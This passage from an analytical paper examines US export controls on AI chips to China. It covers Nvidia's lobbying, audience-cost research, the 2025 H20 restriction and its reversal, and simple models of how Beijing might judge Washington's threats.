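The White House sided with Nvidia. In September 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the act, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration thought the act would interfere with plans to spread American chips around the world and with recent deals to sell chips to China. The Senate passed the act in October as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House had passed a version of the bill without it, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. Huang visited the Capitol on 3 December, and lawmakers left the act out of the final bill.

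Nvidia got what it wanted, and Transport Topics called the result a major lobbying win. Nvidia's campaign may have persuaded the negotiators, but they might have made the same decision without it. Sacks had opposed the act more than two months before Huang's visit, for reasons that fitted the administration's wider policy, and the House had never adopted it. The Senate vote shows that Nvidia could not stop the act there on its own.

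### Pressure for tighter controls

Microsoft and Amazon's position shows that concentrated interests do not all favour exports. In the weighted example, the president counted Nvidia's loss of 2 double, which raised the cost guiding the decision from 5 to 7. If American cloud companies would gain 1 from the diverted chips, and the president counted that double as well, the cost would fall back to 5 and Washington would carry out the cutoff. But the cloud companies' support would fade once the chip shortage ended.

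Some AI developers also favour controls. Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act and on BIS's export controls in the third quarter of 2025, when its quarterly lobbying spending first reached $1 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). By the second quarter of 2026, it was spending more on lobbying than Nvidia, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). These totals cover many subjects besides chips, so they do not show that supporters of controls now outspend opponents. Anthropic defends controls on national security grounds, but controls would also leave its Chinese competitors with less computing power.

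National security has full-time defenders in government, although Olson's theory suggests it should be poorly defended because its benefits are spread over everyone. Officials at the National Security Council work on it whether or not anyone lobbies them, and legislators build careers on opposing China. Transport Topics reported that key members of Trump's cabinet opposed selling even a weakened Blackwell chip to China. After the GAIN AI Act failed, its supporters in Congress turned to other bills.

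### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, during inquiries into a suspected foreign intelligence effort to target him and the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. He returned within two weeks. The Star's *Jensen Huang's departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) reported that some observers expected policy to harden without him. On 16 November BIS issued its rule on rented computing power, which Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes as the first policy response to the affair. Agencies rarely write such a rule in a few days, however, so the affair probably influenced its timing more than its content.

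Trump publicly called for Huang's return on 22 November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board had turned down Huang's offer to come back days earlier, but voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November after hearing from senior government officials. *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that administration officials had spent the weekend planning his return and had offered the company assurances. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said.

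Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher that day, though still 31% below their October record. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Peck, 2026) reports that Huang's departure had helped push the whole stock market into a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak. A president who worries about the stock market has a reason to protect Nvidia that doesn't appear in lobbying disclosures. For Beijing, this is evidence that Trump would give Nvidia's losses extra weight, but it is weaker evidence about a chip cutoff. Licensed sales to China were only 2.1% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, and investors would probably mind losing them much less than losing Huang.

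The episode also shows the government influencing the company. An administration that can help a chief executive regain his job can ask for something in return, including his silence about a future cutoff. There is no public evidence that Trump made such a request.

Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law, but inquiries by Congress and Nvidia were still open after Huang's return. They had not established whether chips were diverted or, if so, who at Nvidia knew. Trump took credit for the board's decision, but the board cited the interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers, and outsiders cannot tell how much his intervention mattered. There is also no evidence that Huang's return changed any decision on export licences, and the November rule stayed in force.

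The affair strengthened congressional supporters of tighter chip controls. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign chip restrictions if Congress attached them to the defence bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of measures passing at up to 65%. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and legislators gained more control over exports. Trump's support for Nvidia's boss may therefore make Congress more likely to restrict the company's sales.

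### What Beijing can learn from lobbying

Visible lobbying is weaker evidence to a foreign government that a threat will be dropped than it seems, because companies lobby against costly policies whether or not they expect to win. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington would carry out a cutoff. It expects Nvidia to lobby hard 90% of the time if Washington is going to back down and 80% of the time if Washington is going to stand firm. Seeing heavy lobbying should lower Beijing's estimate only to 47%, and in the original example it would still concede.

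Beijing would learn more if Nvidia did not lobby hard. With the same numbers, Beijing's estimate should then rise to 0.67. The company might hold back because it had found other buyers for its chips or concluded that officials would not listen.

Heavy lobbying would matter more if Nvidia were selective about when it lobbied. If it lobbied hard in only 30% of the cases where Washington was going to stand firm, seeing it lobby should cut Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington will stand firm from 0.5 to 0.25, and Beijing would refuse to concede. A foreign government therefore has to know how selective the company is, but companies do not even have to state in their lobbying disclosures which side of a bill they took.

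Lobbyists' claims to officials about a policy's cost are also poor evidence of C, since lobbyists gain by exaggerating it. Foster's account of the chip-tracking bill may be an example. A Chinese analyst who believed the industry's public warnings would overestimate what a cutoff would cost the United States, and so underestimate the chance of one.

Access is even weaker evidence of influence than lobbying. Officials may meet a chief executive because they already agree with him, want something from him, or want to hear an objection before overruling it. Early in 2026 Nvidia lobbied the Treasury and the National Security Council, and one of the bills it named concerned remote access to chips. In November BIS issued a rule restricting remote access and stated that those two bodies had written it. If Nvidia had asked them not to restrict remote access, they overruled the request.

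Beijing can learn more about chipmakers' influence from cases in which they and the White House wanted different things. The H20 restriction of April 2025 is therefore a better test than the GAIN AI Act, which both opposed. By July, however, Washington was under pressure to ease the restriction from both Nvidia's lobbying and China's rare earth export controls.

A target can also use the sender's interest groups against it. If the president counts farmers' losses double, Chinese retaliation that costs soybean farmers a given amount will do more to deter Washington than retaliation that costs American households the same amount in total. China bought almost no American soybeans for months before agreeing in October 2025 to resume purchases.

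## Who would punish a government for backing down

Chipmakers and exporters give a president reasons to drop a threat. The audience cost (A), the political punishment for dropping it, is a reason to stand by it. So far A has been an invented number. For a chip threat, A is above zero only if someone in the United States would notice a retreat, object to it and be able to punish it.

### How a public threat could bind a leader

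The idea comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis as a war of attrition between two leaders. At every point, each leader can fight, escalate or give way. Giving way carries an audience cost, which grows the longer the public dispute lasts. A bluffer would prefer to give way early, while the cost is low, so each leader can learn something from the other's not having done so. If the dispute lasts long enough, a leader who would not have fought over the issue at the start may come to prefer fighting to giving way.

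A leader who gives way loses whatever was in dispute and suffers politically for losing it, whether or not he made a threat. Fearon defined the audience cost as only the additional political damage from having threatened first. If Washington sells China a powerful chip, some legislators will attack the sale. The audience cost includes only the additional anger they feel because Washington had said it would not sell.

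This added penalty can make a threat more believable only if several conditions hold. The threat must be public, and clear enough that people can tell when the leader has dropped it. People at home must hear about the retreat, which is why Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the theory needs a free press. The public must dislike the retreat more than if the leader had made no threat, and must be able to punish the leader. The target also has to know all this, or it will have no added reason to believe the threat.

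### What survey experiments measured

Audience costs are hard to measure from past crises, because leaders who expect a heavy punishment avoid making threats they might have to drop. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used a survey experiment instead. A national sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country whose army was taking over its neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out, and the others read that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions. Disapproval of the president was 33% when he stayed out and 49% when he made the empty threat.

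Politicians seem to expect this reaction. For *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) gave nearly the same story to 47 British members of parliament and asked how voters would respond. Among those who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. With so few respondents, the true gap could be anywhere from about 19 to 66 points.

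The 16 points may overstate A. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that people can punish a leader for being inconsistent or for threatening force at all, which they call a belligerence cost. Tomz's comparison combines the two, because only one group read about a threat. A president who makes an unpopular threat incurs the belligerence cost immediately and can't undo it by following through, so only the punishment for inconsistency gives him a reason to act.

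A good excuse also reduces the punishment. In *When Backing Down is the Right Decision* (2012), an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, Americans were much more forgiving when the president cited new information that made retreat sensible. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, found the same effect. In *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), by Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, Republicans and Democrats both punished Donald Trump for an empty threat, but they punished him less if he explained that backing down was in America's interest, an explanation any president can give for any retreat.

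Levy and colleagues also tested a broken promise to stay out of a conflict, and found that the public minded it less than a dropped threat. If the same is true of trade, American voters would do more to hold a president to a threat against China than to a promise to keep supplying it. The penalty for breaking that promise (B) would then have to come mostly from abroad.

### Threats of sanctions and tariffs

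Most of these experiments concern military force. An exception is Thomson's *Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs* (2016), in which 657 American adults read that Kazakhstan had invaded Uzbekistan. In the scenario, the president threatened either sanctions or troops, then either followed through or backed down. Some respondents read that the invasion endangered US national security, and others that it did not. All respondents rated the president's handling of the crisis from 0 to 10.

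| Threat and crisis | Approval if carried out | Approval if dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, US security at risk | 7.28 | 3.57 |
| Sanctions, US security not at risk | 7.13 | 4.02 |
| Force, US security at risk | 7.10 | 4.52 |
| Force, US security not at risk | 4.99 | 5.12 |

Backing down from sanctions hurt the president's ratings more than backing down from force. Thomson's explanation is that dropping a military threat at least spares the country a war, while sanctions look cheap, so dropping them spares nobody much. The study compared him with a president who followed through rather than one who made no threat, so part of the gap in ratings is support for sanctions. But respondents also rated the president just after he made the threat. When US security was not at risk, 64% of those who then read that he had dropped the sanctions lowered their rating, and 18% raised it.

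*Trade Rage* (Casler and Clark 2021) found the opposite for tariffs, in experiments run in January and April 2019, during the trade war between the United States and China. Respondents read about a president who left tariffs alone, threatened to raise them and backed down, or threatened to raise them and did so. They rated him lower for making the threat, but generally supported backing down. Their written answers suggest that they did not want to pay higher prices.

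The two results are compatible if people punish a retreat from a policy that costs them nothing and welcome a retreat from one that would cost them money. In that case the audience cost (A) depends partly on the sender cost (C), although the model treats them as separate. To most voters, a chip cutoff that hurt only Nvidia would look like Thomson's sanctions, while one that led China to withhold rare earths, closing car plants in Ohio, would look more like a tariff. Suppose C is 5 in the original example, just below Washington's limit of 6. If retaliation raises C to 6 and turns an audience cost of 1 into a reward of 1 for retreating, the limit falls to 4, which is below C, and the threat becomes a bluff.

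This is a guess about how voters would treat chips. *US Public and Economic Coercion* (2026), a plan for a new experiment, points out that little is known about American opinion on economic coercion, including how much people would pay for it.

### Whether leaders in real crises behave this way

A president may lose less support by backing down from a threat than by carrying it out. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, note that Tomz did not compare the support a president loses by backing down with the support he loses by going to war. If war would lose him more, his threat is not credible, however much people dislike bluffing. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) applies similar reasoning to North Korea. Large majorities of Americans do not want war with a nuclear-armed state, so they would not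 think a president incompetent for avoiding one, and North Korea's leaders know this.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched international crises since 1945 for leaders whose publics punished them for backing down from a threat, and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public opposed using force before the threat and then punished the leader for not using it, which would have been the clearest proof. The Suez crisis of 1956 was the most likely case because Britain gave Egypt an unusually clear ultimatum, yet the British public did not punish the government for backing down. Where the public did punish a leader, it had usually wanted a hard line before anyone made a threat.

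Snyder and Borghard think leaders seldom risk being punished for backing down. They cite an older study of twentieth-century crises that found no threat that committed a leader to anything he was not already committed to. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without naming them. If they later wanted to retreat, they could say that the other side's action was not the kind they had meant, or that the other side had given them something else in return.

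Targets may not notice audience costs either. People tend to see a foreign government as a single actor doing what it wants, and to overlook its leader's worries about voters. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similarly negative conclusion in 2012 after studying great-power crises. Fearon uses President Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis as a motivating example, but Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not seriously consider American domestic politics.

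Defenders of the theory reply that the selection effect hides the cases where audience costs worked, including those in which the target gave in early. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this but answer that leaders do sometimes drop threats, and that historians can then check what happened to those leaders.

Newer evidence supports the theory on one point, that people in a threatened country expect a leader who backs down to lose approval at home. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026), 1,404 Americans read that a foreign country wanted the United States to give up a military base near its border. If its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, respondents estimated his approval among his own people to be 28.6 points lower than if he had made no threat. They judged dictators and elected leaders about equally, which fits the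 finding of Walentek and colleagues that threats by more democratic senders were no more successful. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) estimates audience costs from real disputes and finds that they depend on press freedom and on the rules for appointing and removing leaders, as well as on regime type.

People disapprove of a dropped threat when a survey describes one to them, and they can imagine foreigners disapproving too. These findings don't answer Snyder and Borghard's best objection, which is that a survey draws respondents' attention to the dropped threat and the news often doesn't. This matters more for chips than for war, because voters are more likely to hear about a recalled aircraft carrier than about an export licence.

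### Who notices a retreat over chips

The US government rarely threatens to withhold chips in a way that lets the public hold it to the threat. BIS's published rules contain many pages of technical thresholds, and its letters to companies are private. The public learned of the H20 letter because Nvidia had to warn its shareholders about the money it would lose. That letter also made no demand on China. Without a demand and a deadline, voters can't tell when the president has failed to act. Officials can quietly approve pending licences without breaking a promise that voters remember.

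The July 2025 reversal drew objections from legislators in both parties the day after Nvidia announced that it expected licences for the H20. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, said he had "strongly supported" the restriction and would ask the Commerce Department for an explanation. He wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later that week. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, called the decision "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's earlier position. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused the administration of "appeasing" Nvidia's chief executive.

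Krishnamoorthi's complaint is the closest to an audience cost, because he objected to the inconsistency. But he also called the decision misguided, and both he and Moolenaar had urged the administration to control the H20 in January 2025, three months before it did. They would have attacked H20 sales even if the April letter had never existed. Most of their anger was therefore about the policy, as Snyder and Borghard would predict.

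The administration offered the kinds of excuses that, in experiments, reduce the punishment for backing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that Huawei already had an equivalent chip, which amounts to citing new information. He also presented the sales as part of a bargain in which both governments got things they wanted, and it is hard to accuse a president of dropping a threat if he can say he got something in return.

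Security specialists noticed the resumption too. Within two days, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called it a mistake and asked for tighter controls in *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Such specialists can't remove a president, but they can keep a retreat from being forgotten because they brief legislators, write for newspapers and sometimes join the government.

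Allies have a more direct way to punish Washington. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that allies would wonder why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking machines when the United States was "prepared to trade them away". If the Netherlands and Japan enforce the next cutoff less strictly, p falls. A president who cares about the next cutoff has some reason to avoid this, but one who cares mainly about the current trade deal has very little.

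Investors follow chip licences more closely than any other group, and they would mostly reward a retreat, so A is negative for this audience. An announcement that Nvidia may sell in China again raises its expected revenue, and a president who helped to bring back the company's chief executive would probably welcome the effect on its shares. In Washington, the most attentive critics of a retreat in July 2025 were a few dozen legislators and analysts, and they did not stop it.

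### Congress after the 2026 midterms

Those critics will gain power in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, which they won in November 2026. Democrats are already investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers and the administration's licensing of those sales, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

The majority party in Congress chairs the committees, which can call officials to testify and demand documents from the Commerce Department. Warren is in line to chair the Senate committee that oversees export controls. A letter to a chipmaker or a sudden batch of approvals would be much harder to keep quiet than in 2025, so a retreat is more likely to become public.

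The means of punishing a president for backing down have weakened. Democrats can attach chip restrictions to bills the president needs, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Voters can't punish Trump by denying him another term, because he is already constitutionally barred from one. Snyder and Borghard mention that leaders who can't be re-elected may not care if they are caught bluffing. Trump's party will care about the 2028 presidential election, but chip licences are unlikely to decide it.

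A larger problem with treating the new Congress as a source of A is that its leading critics, judging by July 2025, object to selling China advanced chips whether or not Washington has threatened to stop. Suppose Congress imposes a political cost of 2 on any president who allows the sales. Backing down then costs Washington 3 instead of 1, so it would carry out a cutoff that cost it up to 8. But keeping its promise after China has complied also costs it 2, so it would keep the promise only if a cutoff would cost at least 5. The range of C at which both the threat and the promise hold moves from 3–6 to 5–8. An audience that punished only inconsistency would have raised the upper limit without changing the lower one.

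In the model, a Congress hostile to chip sales has the same effect as a higher denial value (D). Beijing should take a threat more seriously in 2027 than in 2025, and a promise of supply less seriously. A president who offered chips in return for inspections could face hearings before inspections began. Legislators might accept the sales if they valued the inspections enough, but their statements about the H20 don't show what they would accept in return.

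Kenneth Schultz, another political scientist, gives a different reason to expect firmer threats. He argues that a democratic leader's threat is more believable when the opposition party supports it, because the target can see that the country is united. Democrats who have spent two years demanding tighter controls would find it awkward to oppose a cutoff. But they might stop supporting it if China retaliated. If car plants closed because they couldn't get magnets, Democrats could easily say that they had wanted controls but not this president's handling of them.

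### The audience in the target country

China's leaders have an audience too, and a public threat may make it harder for them to give in. Takei and colleagues cite several experiments in China which suggest that audience costs exist there. Of the British members of parliament whom Tomz interviewed, 46% said the leader of a democracy was more likely to lose power after backing down, 32% said a dictator was, and the rest saw no difference. Those who chose the dictator pointed out that a dictator can't share the blame and depends on looking strong.

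Publicity can therefore raise the cost of conceding (K) along with A. In the original example, Beijing thinks any C from 3 to 9 is equally likely, so it believes there is a 0.5 chance that Washington will act. It concedes because that is above its threshold of 0.38. Suppose the president now repeats the threat on television. That raises A from 1 to 2, and Beijing's belief rises to 0.67. But if the speech also makes inspections look like a national humiliation and doubles K to 10, Beijing will concede only if its belief reaches 0.71, so making the threat public causes it to fail.

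The Chinese government also controls much of what its public hears. If Washington made its demand privately, Beijing could present foreign inspectors as part of its own policy on AI safety, which it could not do convincingly after an American president had announced a deadline. Keeping the threat private may not make it much less credible, since Americans in survey experiments find private threats believable and public ones only slightly more so. But the American public could not punish a president for abandoning a threat it never heard, so Beijing would need some other reason to believe a private one.

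## The H20 restriction and its reversal in 2025

Beijing can also judge a threat by what Washington did last time. The United States restricted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the restriction in July. The lesson for Beijing depends on why Washington changed course, and American officials gave several explanations that are hard to reconcile.

### From a compliant chip to a restricted one

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 in response to tighter US controls. It cut the chip's raw computing power to stay within the legal limits, which made the H20 a poor choice for training large AI models, as Rhodium Group explains. But Nvidia also improved the memory, which made the chip very good at inference, the work of running a trained model for users.

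In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with leading American ones. Some people in Washington took this as proof that the controls had failed. Others wanted to extend them to inference chips such as the H20, to make it harder for Chinese companies to offer their models to large numbers of users.

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, or to any company headquartered there. The requirement also covered any chip that could move data to its memory, or to other chips, as fast as the H20. Officials said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Nvidia's notice to investors (2025). On 14 April they added that it would last "for the indefinite future". China had begun to restrict rare earth exports on 4 April, and Washington had raised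 its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% on 9 April.

### From Geneva to the 15% arrangement

The Geneva talks in May left the H20 restriction in place. Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of the month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the two presidents would have to get involved. The London talks in June produced the agreement on rare earths and chip-design software.

Bessent told Congress that month that the agreement was not a "quid pro quo". When a legislator asked whether the administration planned to ease controls on advanced chips, he replied that it had "done just the opposite". He cited the H20 as an example, calling it "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip", according to Export Compliance Daily.

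Jensen Huang met President Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licences. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) reported that AMD had received similar assurances about its own chip for China.

On 15 July Bessent told Bloomberg TV that the government would approve the sales if it judged that Huawei or another Chinese company already had an equivalent chip, and he suggested that one did. Asked why the administration had changed its mind, he described the restriction as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

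Officials began reviewing the licence applications in late July. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. He said he had personally negotiated the deal with Huang, according to Razdan's *Trump confirms deal with Nvidia chief*. He also suggested that he might allow Nvidia to sell China a weakened Blackwell chip.

Very little trade followed. On 27 August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that a few Chinese customers had licences but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. She said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the political problems were resolved. Nvidia eventually earned only about $60 million under those licences, according to its annual report, partly because Beijing had begun to discourage Chinese companies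 from buying the chip.

### Whether the April restriction was a threat

The official reason for the April restriction was to deny access to the chips for use in a supercomputer. The restriction was not an open threat, because the US government made no public demand, set no deadline and stopped the sales at once.

Bessent's explanation in July would make the restriction coercion instead. American negotiators may have made a private demand in Geneva, or the United States may have restricted the chip to keep it from China and found later that Beijing would give something to get it back. Bessent may also have supplied the bargaining purpose afterwards to explain a retreat, since officials had not claimed it before July. His testimony in June also counts against a private bargain, though if he had just traded away a national security control, he would have had good reason to deny it to Congress.

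Washington imposed the H20 cutoff without warning, at a cost to Nvidia of billions of dollars, and later reversed it. Because Washington had not threatened the cutoff first, the reversal can't show that it bluffs. For chips, failing to keep a cutoff in place may matter more than bluffing, because China could get through a short interruption with the chips it already owns.

The April letter may also have made US promises to keep supplying chips less credible. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the published limits, and Chinese companies could order it legally until Washington restricted it. If the US offered China a steady supply of a permitted chip in return for limits on AI, a Chinese official could reasonably ask how long the chip would stay permitted.

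### A trade for rare earths

One reading is that Washington allowed H20 sales in exchange for Chinese minerals. Several officials said more or less this in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the sales were a concession in return for rare earth magnets, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called them part of the overall trade negotiation. Bessent called the exchange part of a "mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted. Ray Wang, a Futurum Group analyst interviewed in *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon 2025), also thought the licences were part of the trade truce.

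The dates fit this explanation less well. If Washington conceded H20 sales as part of the June agreement, Bessent misled Congress when he cited the restriction as proof that controls were getting tighter. Perhaps the two governments had agreed to keep the concession quiet for a month, or perhaps Washington added it in July because China was still slow to release its minerals.

Beijing's behaviour afterwards was also odd for a buyer. Gordon reports that Chinese officials warned companies doing government-related work against using Nvidia's chips, and that regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 posed a security risk. Chinese energy-efficiency rules already technically barred data centres from installing the H20, though China may not have enforced them. Beijing may have cared less about the chips than about getting Washington to bargain over them. Christopher Padilla, the former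 Commerce Department official, wrote that China had been trying for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded".

On this reading, Washington gave up the restriction to get something it badly needed, as a determined government might, so the reversal does not show that it would drop a threat for nothing. Beijing should still expect to be able to win such a concession again for as long as American factories depend on Chinese magnets. The next chip cutoff might begin on schedule and then end once the magnet shortages became painful enough.

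### A new judgement about the chip

The administration may instead have decided that selling the H20 did little harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks called it "a heavily deprecated chip" and Trump called it "obsolete". Bessent's comparison with Huawei rests on foreign availability, an old export-control principle that a government gains little by restricting a product the target can get elsewhere.

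Rhodium Group describes the reversal as a change of strategy. The Biden administration wanted to "freeze" the level of chips that China could buy, so that the American lead would grow each year. Under the new "sliding scale", Washington would permit better chips as Huawei's improved, but would always withhold the best ones. Officials also argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers on American software and take customers from Huawei.

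If this was a technical judgement, it changed quickly, because Bessent was still calling the H20 "very upper-end" in June. There is no public sign that Huawei's chips improved much in the following month. Equivalent chips are also of limited use to China if Huawei can't make enough of them. FDD, a think tank that opposed the sales, argued that the H20's memory made it essential for deploying AI, and that Chinese military units had chosen not to buy domestic chips because they performed worse. Rhodium Group also thought the foreign-availability argument relied on an overestimate of Huawei's capacity.

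A more modest version of this reading is easier to defend. Officials may have always thought the H20 mattered somewhat, then decided in July that it mattered less than they had assumed. That would lower the denial value (D), and with it the highest sender cost Washington would accept. But D would fall only for the H20 and similar chips, so Beijing would have no reason to expect weakness over Blackwell.

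The sliding scale gives Beijing a way to weaken later threats. Each improvement in Huawei's chips would move the limit, and Rhodium Group notes that this would give China another reason to support its own chipmakers, since their progress would force Washington to permit more. Sherman argues in *Understanding the US' Flip-Flop on Nvidia Chips and China* that the limit could also move because what the administration considers "too risky" can change even if security conditions have not. Huang had already said in Beijing that he hoped to sell China more advanced chips.

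### Yielding to Nvidia

The third explanation is that Nvidia persuaded Trump to change his mind. Huang spent the months after April travelling with Trump, testifying to Congress and cultivating officials who favoured trade, according to the New York Times account that opens OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. Fortune (2025) noted that Sacks was one of the allies he worked with. The assurance of licences came four days after the White House meeting, and the officials who defended it repeated Nvidia's argument that American chips would keep China dependent.

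AP's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales* (2025) reported that Huang played down his part when reporters asked about it in Beijing. This is weak evidence that the administration didn't simply give in to Nvidia, since a chief executive gains nothing by boasting that he changed a president's mind. The better evidence is that Nvidia did not get all it wanted. It had to accept the 15% share in August, and Kress was still asking that month for permission to sell Blackwell chips in China. Nvidia's lobbying had also failed to bring the H20 back in May and June.

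If this reading is right, American resolve depends on how much Nvidia stands to lose. Beijing should take a threat less seriously if carrying it out would cost the company a tenth of its revenue, as the H20 restriction did, than if it would cost 2%.

These explanations can each be partly true. A change of mind about the chip does not explain what Bessent said in June. The mineral shortage explains why officials wanted something to offer China, but not why they chose the H20 or waited until July. Huang's visit explains the choice and the date, but his lobbying had achieved little before the shortage. Most probably, China's pressure made officials willing to give up a control, and Nvidia persuaded them that they would lose little by giving up this one.

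### How much the reversal should change Beijing's belief

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence, based on how likely that evidence would be under each possible explanation. Suppose that before the reversal Beijing saw a 60% chance that Washington was resolved, close to the rate at which senders in past cases imposed sanctions on targets that refused. Suppose also that a resolved government would reverse a restriction like this one 20% of the time, and an unresolved government 70% of the time.

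Out of 100 such governments, 60 would be resolved and 12 of those would reverse. Of the 40 unresolved governments, 28 would reverse. That makes 40 reversals, of which 12 come from resolved governments, so Beijing's belief falls to 12/40, or 0.30. Written as a formula:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.30

If a resolved government is certain to carry out its next threat and an unresolved one is certain not to, then the model's q, Beijing's belief that Washington will act, is also 0.30. In the original example, Beijing concedes only if q is at least 0.38, so it now refuses, though it would have conceded before the reversal.

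The 20% figure is based on the assumption that resolved governments rarely reverse, which makes sense if pressure from a company is the only reason to do so. A resolved government might be much more willing to reverse in exchange for rare earths. If it would make that trade half the time, 30 of the 60 resolved governments would reverse. Beijing's belief that the government is resolved would then be 30/58, or about 0.52, and Beijing would still concede. If the H20 had become so outdated that both kinds of government were equally likely to release it, Beijing would learn nothing about resolve from the reversal, and its belief would stay at 0.6.

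| Main reason for the reversal | Chance that a resolved government reverses | Chance that an unresolved government reverses | Beijing's belief afterwards | Beijing's response to the next threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from Nvidia | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Trade for rare earths | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.52 | Concede |
| New judgement about the chip | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.60 | Concede |

Beijing concedes instead of refusing if the chance that a resolved government reverses is above about 0.29. Nobody could estimate that chance accurately enough to be sure whether it is above or below 0.29. The result also depends on Beijing's initial belief that the government is resolved. If that belief started at 0.7 instead of 0.6, it would end at 0.4 even on the least favourable assumption, and Beijing would still concede. A second reversal with the same probabilities as the first would lower that belief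 from 0.30 to 0.11.

The 0.52 also overstates the strength of Washington's threat, because it measures only Beijing's belief that the next cutoff would begin. If Beijing expects to negotiate an end to the cutoff within a few months, it expects to lose less. Suppose that halves China's loss (L) from 12 to 6. Beijing then concedes only if its belief reaches 0.71, so it refuses at 0.52. If a government trades its restrictions away, its threats can therefore fail even when it keeps a reputation for carrying them out.

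The calculation also assumes that Washington is a single sender with a fixed level of resolve. Rhodium Group found that the White House, the National Security Council and BIS were poorly coordinated in mid-2025. While the White House was allowing H20 sales to resume, BIS was drafting tougher measures, including the affiliates rule issued in September. Beijing might reasonably have come to doubt the president's resolve more without changing its view of the export-control officials. Scholars who doubt that governments acquire reputations would advise Beijing to ignore the reversal and look at what Washington has at stake now.

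### What a share of the revenue does to the sender's cost

The 15% arrangement gave the government a direct financial interest in the trade it might threaten to stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that without the restriction, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025 and would have owed the government $1.1 billion on those sales. A president who ordered a cutoff would give up the government's share of sales.

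In the model, the share does not add to the sender cost (C) if the price and quantity of chips stay the same, because it only moves money from Nvidia to the Treasury, and both are American. C would rise if Nvidia could charge Chinese customers more to cover the payment, because the United States would then earn more from each chip, but Nvidia has had to absorb the later 25% tariff on the H200.

The share can also raise C by encouraging officials to license more sales, which increases the trade Washington would lose in a cutoff. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses". Bessent gave some grounds for this worry when he called the arrangement a "beta test" and asked why the government should not extend it to other industries.

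A president may also care more about public revenue than about Nvidia's profits. Suppose a cutoff would cost the United States 5.5, below the limit of 6 in the original example, and that 0.75 of this is the Treasury's share. If the president counts the Treasury's losses double, he treats the cost as 6.25 and backs down. If he already counted Nvidia's losses double, the Treasury's share would make no difference, because it would only shift losses from Nvidia to the Treasury and he would weight both equally. The share might even reduce the lobbying a little, because Nvidia would have less to lose.

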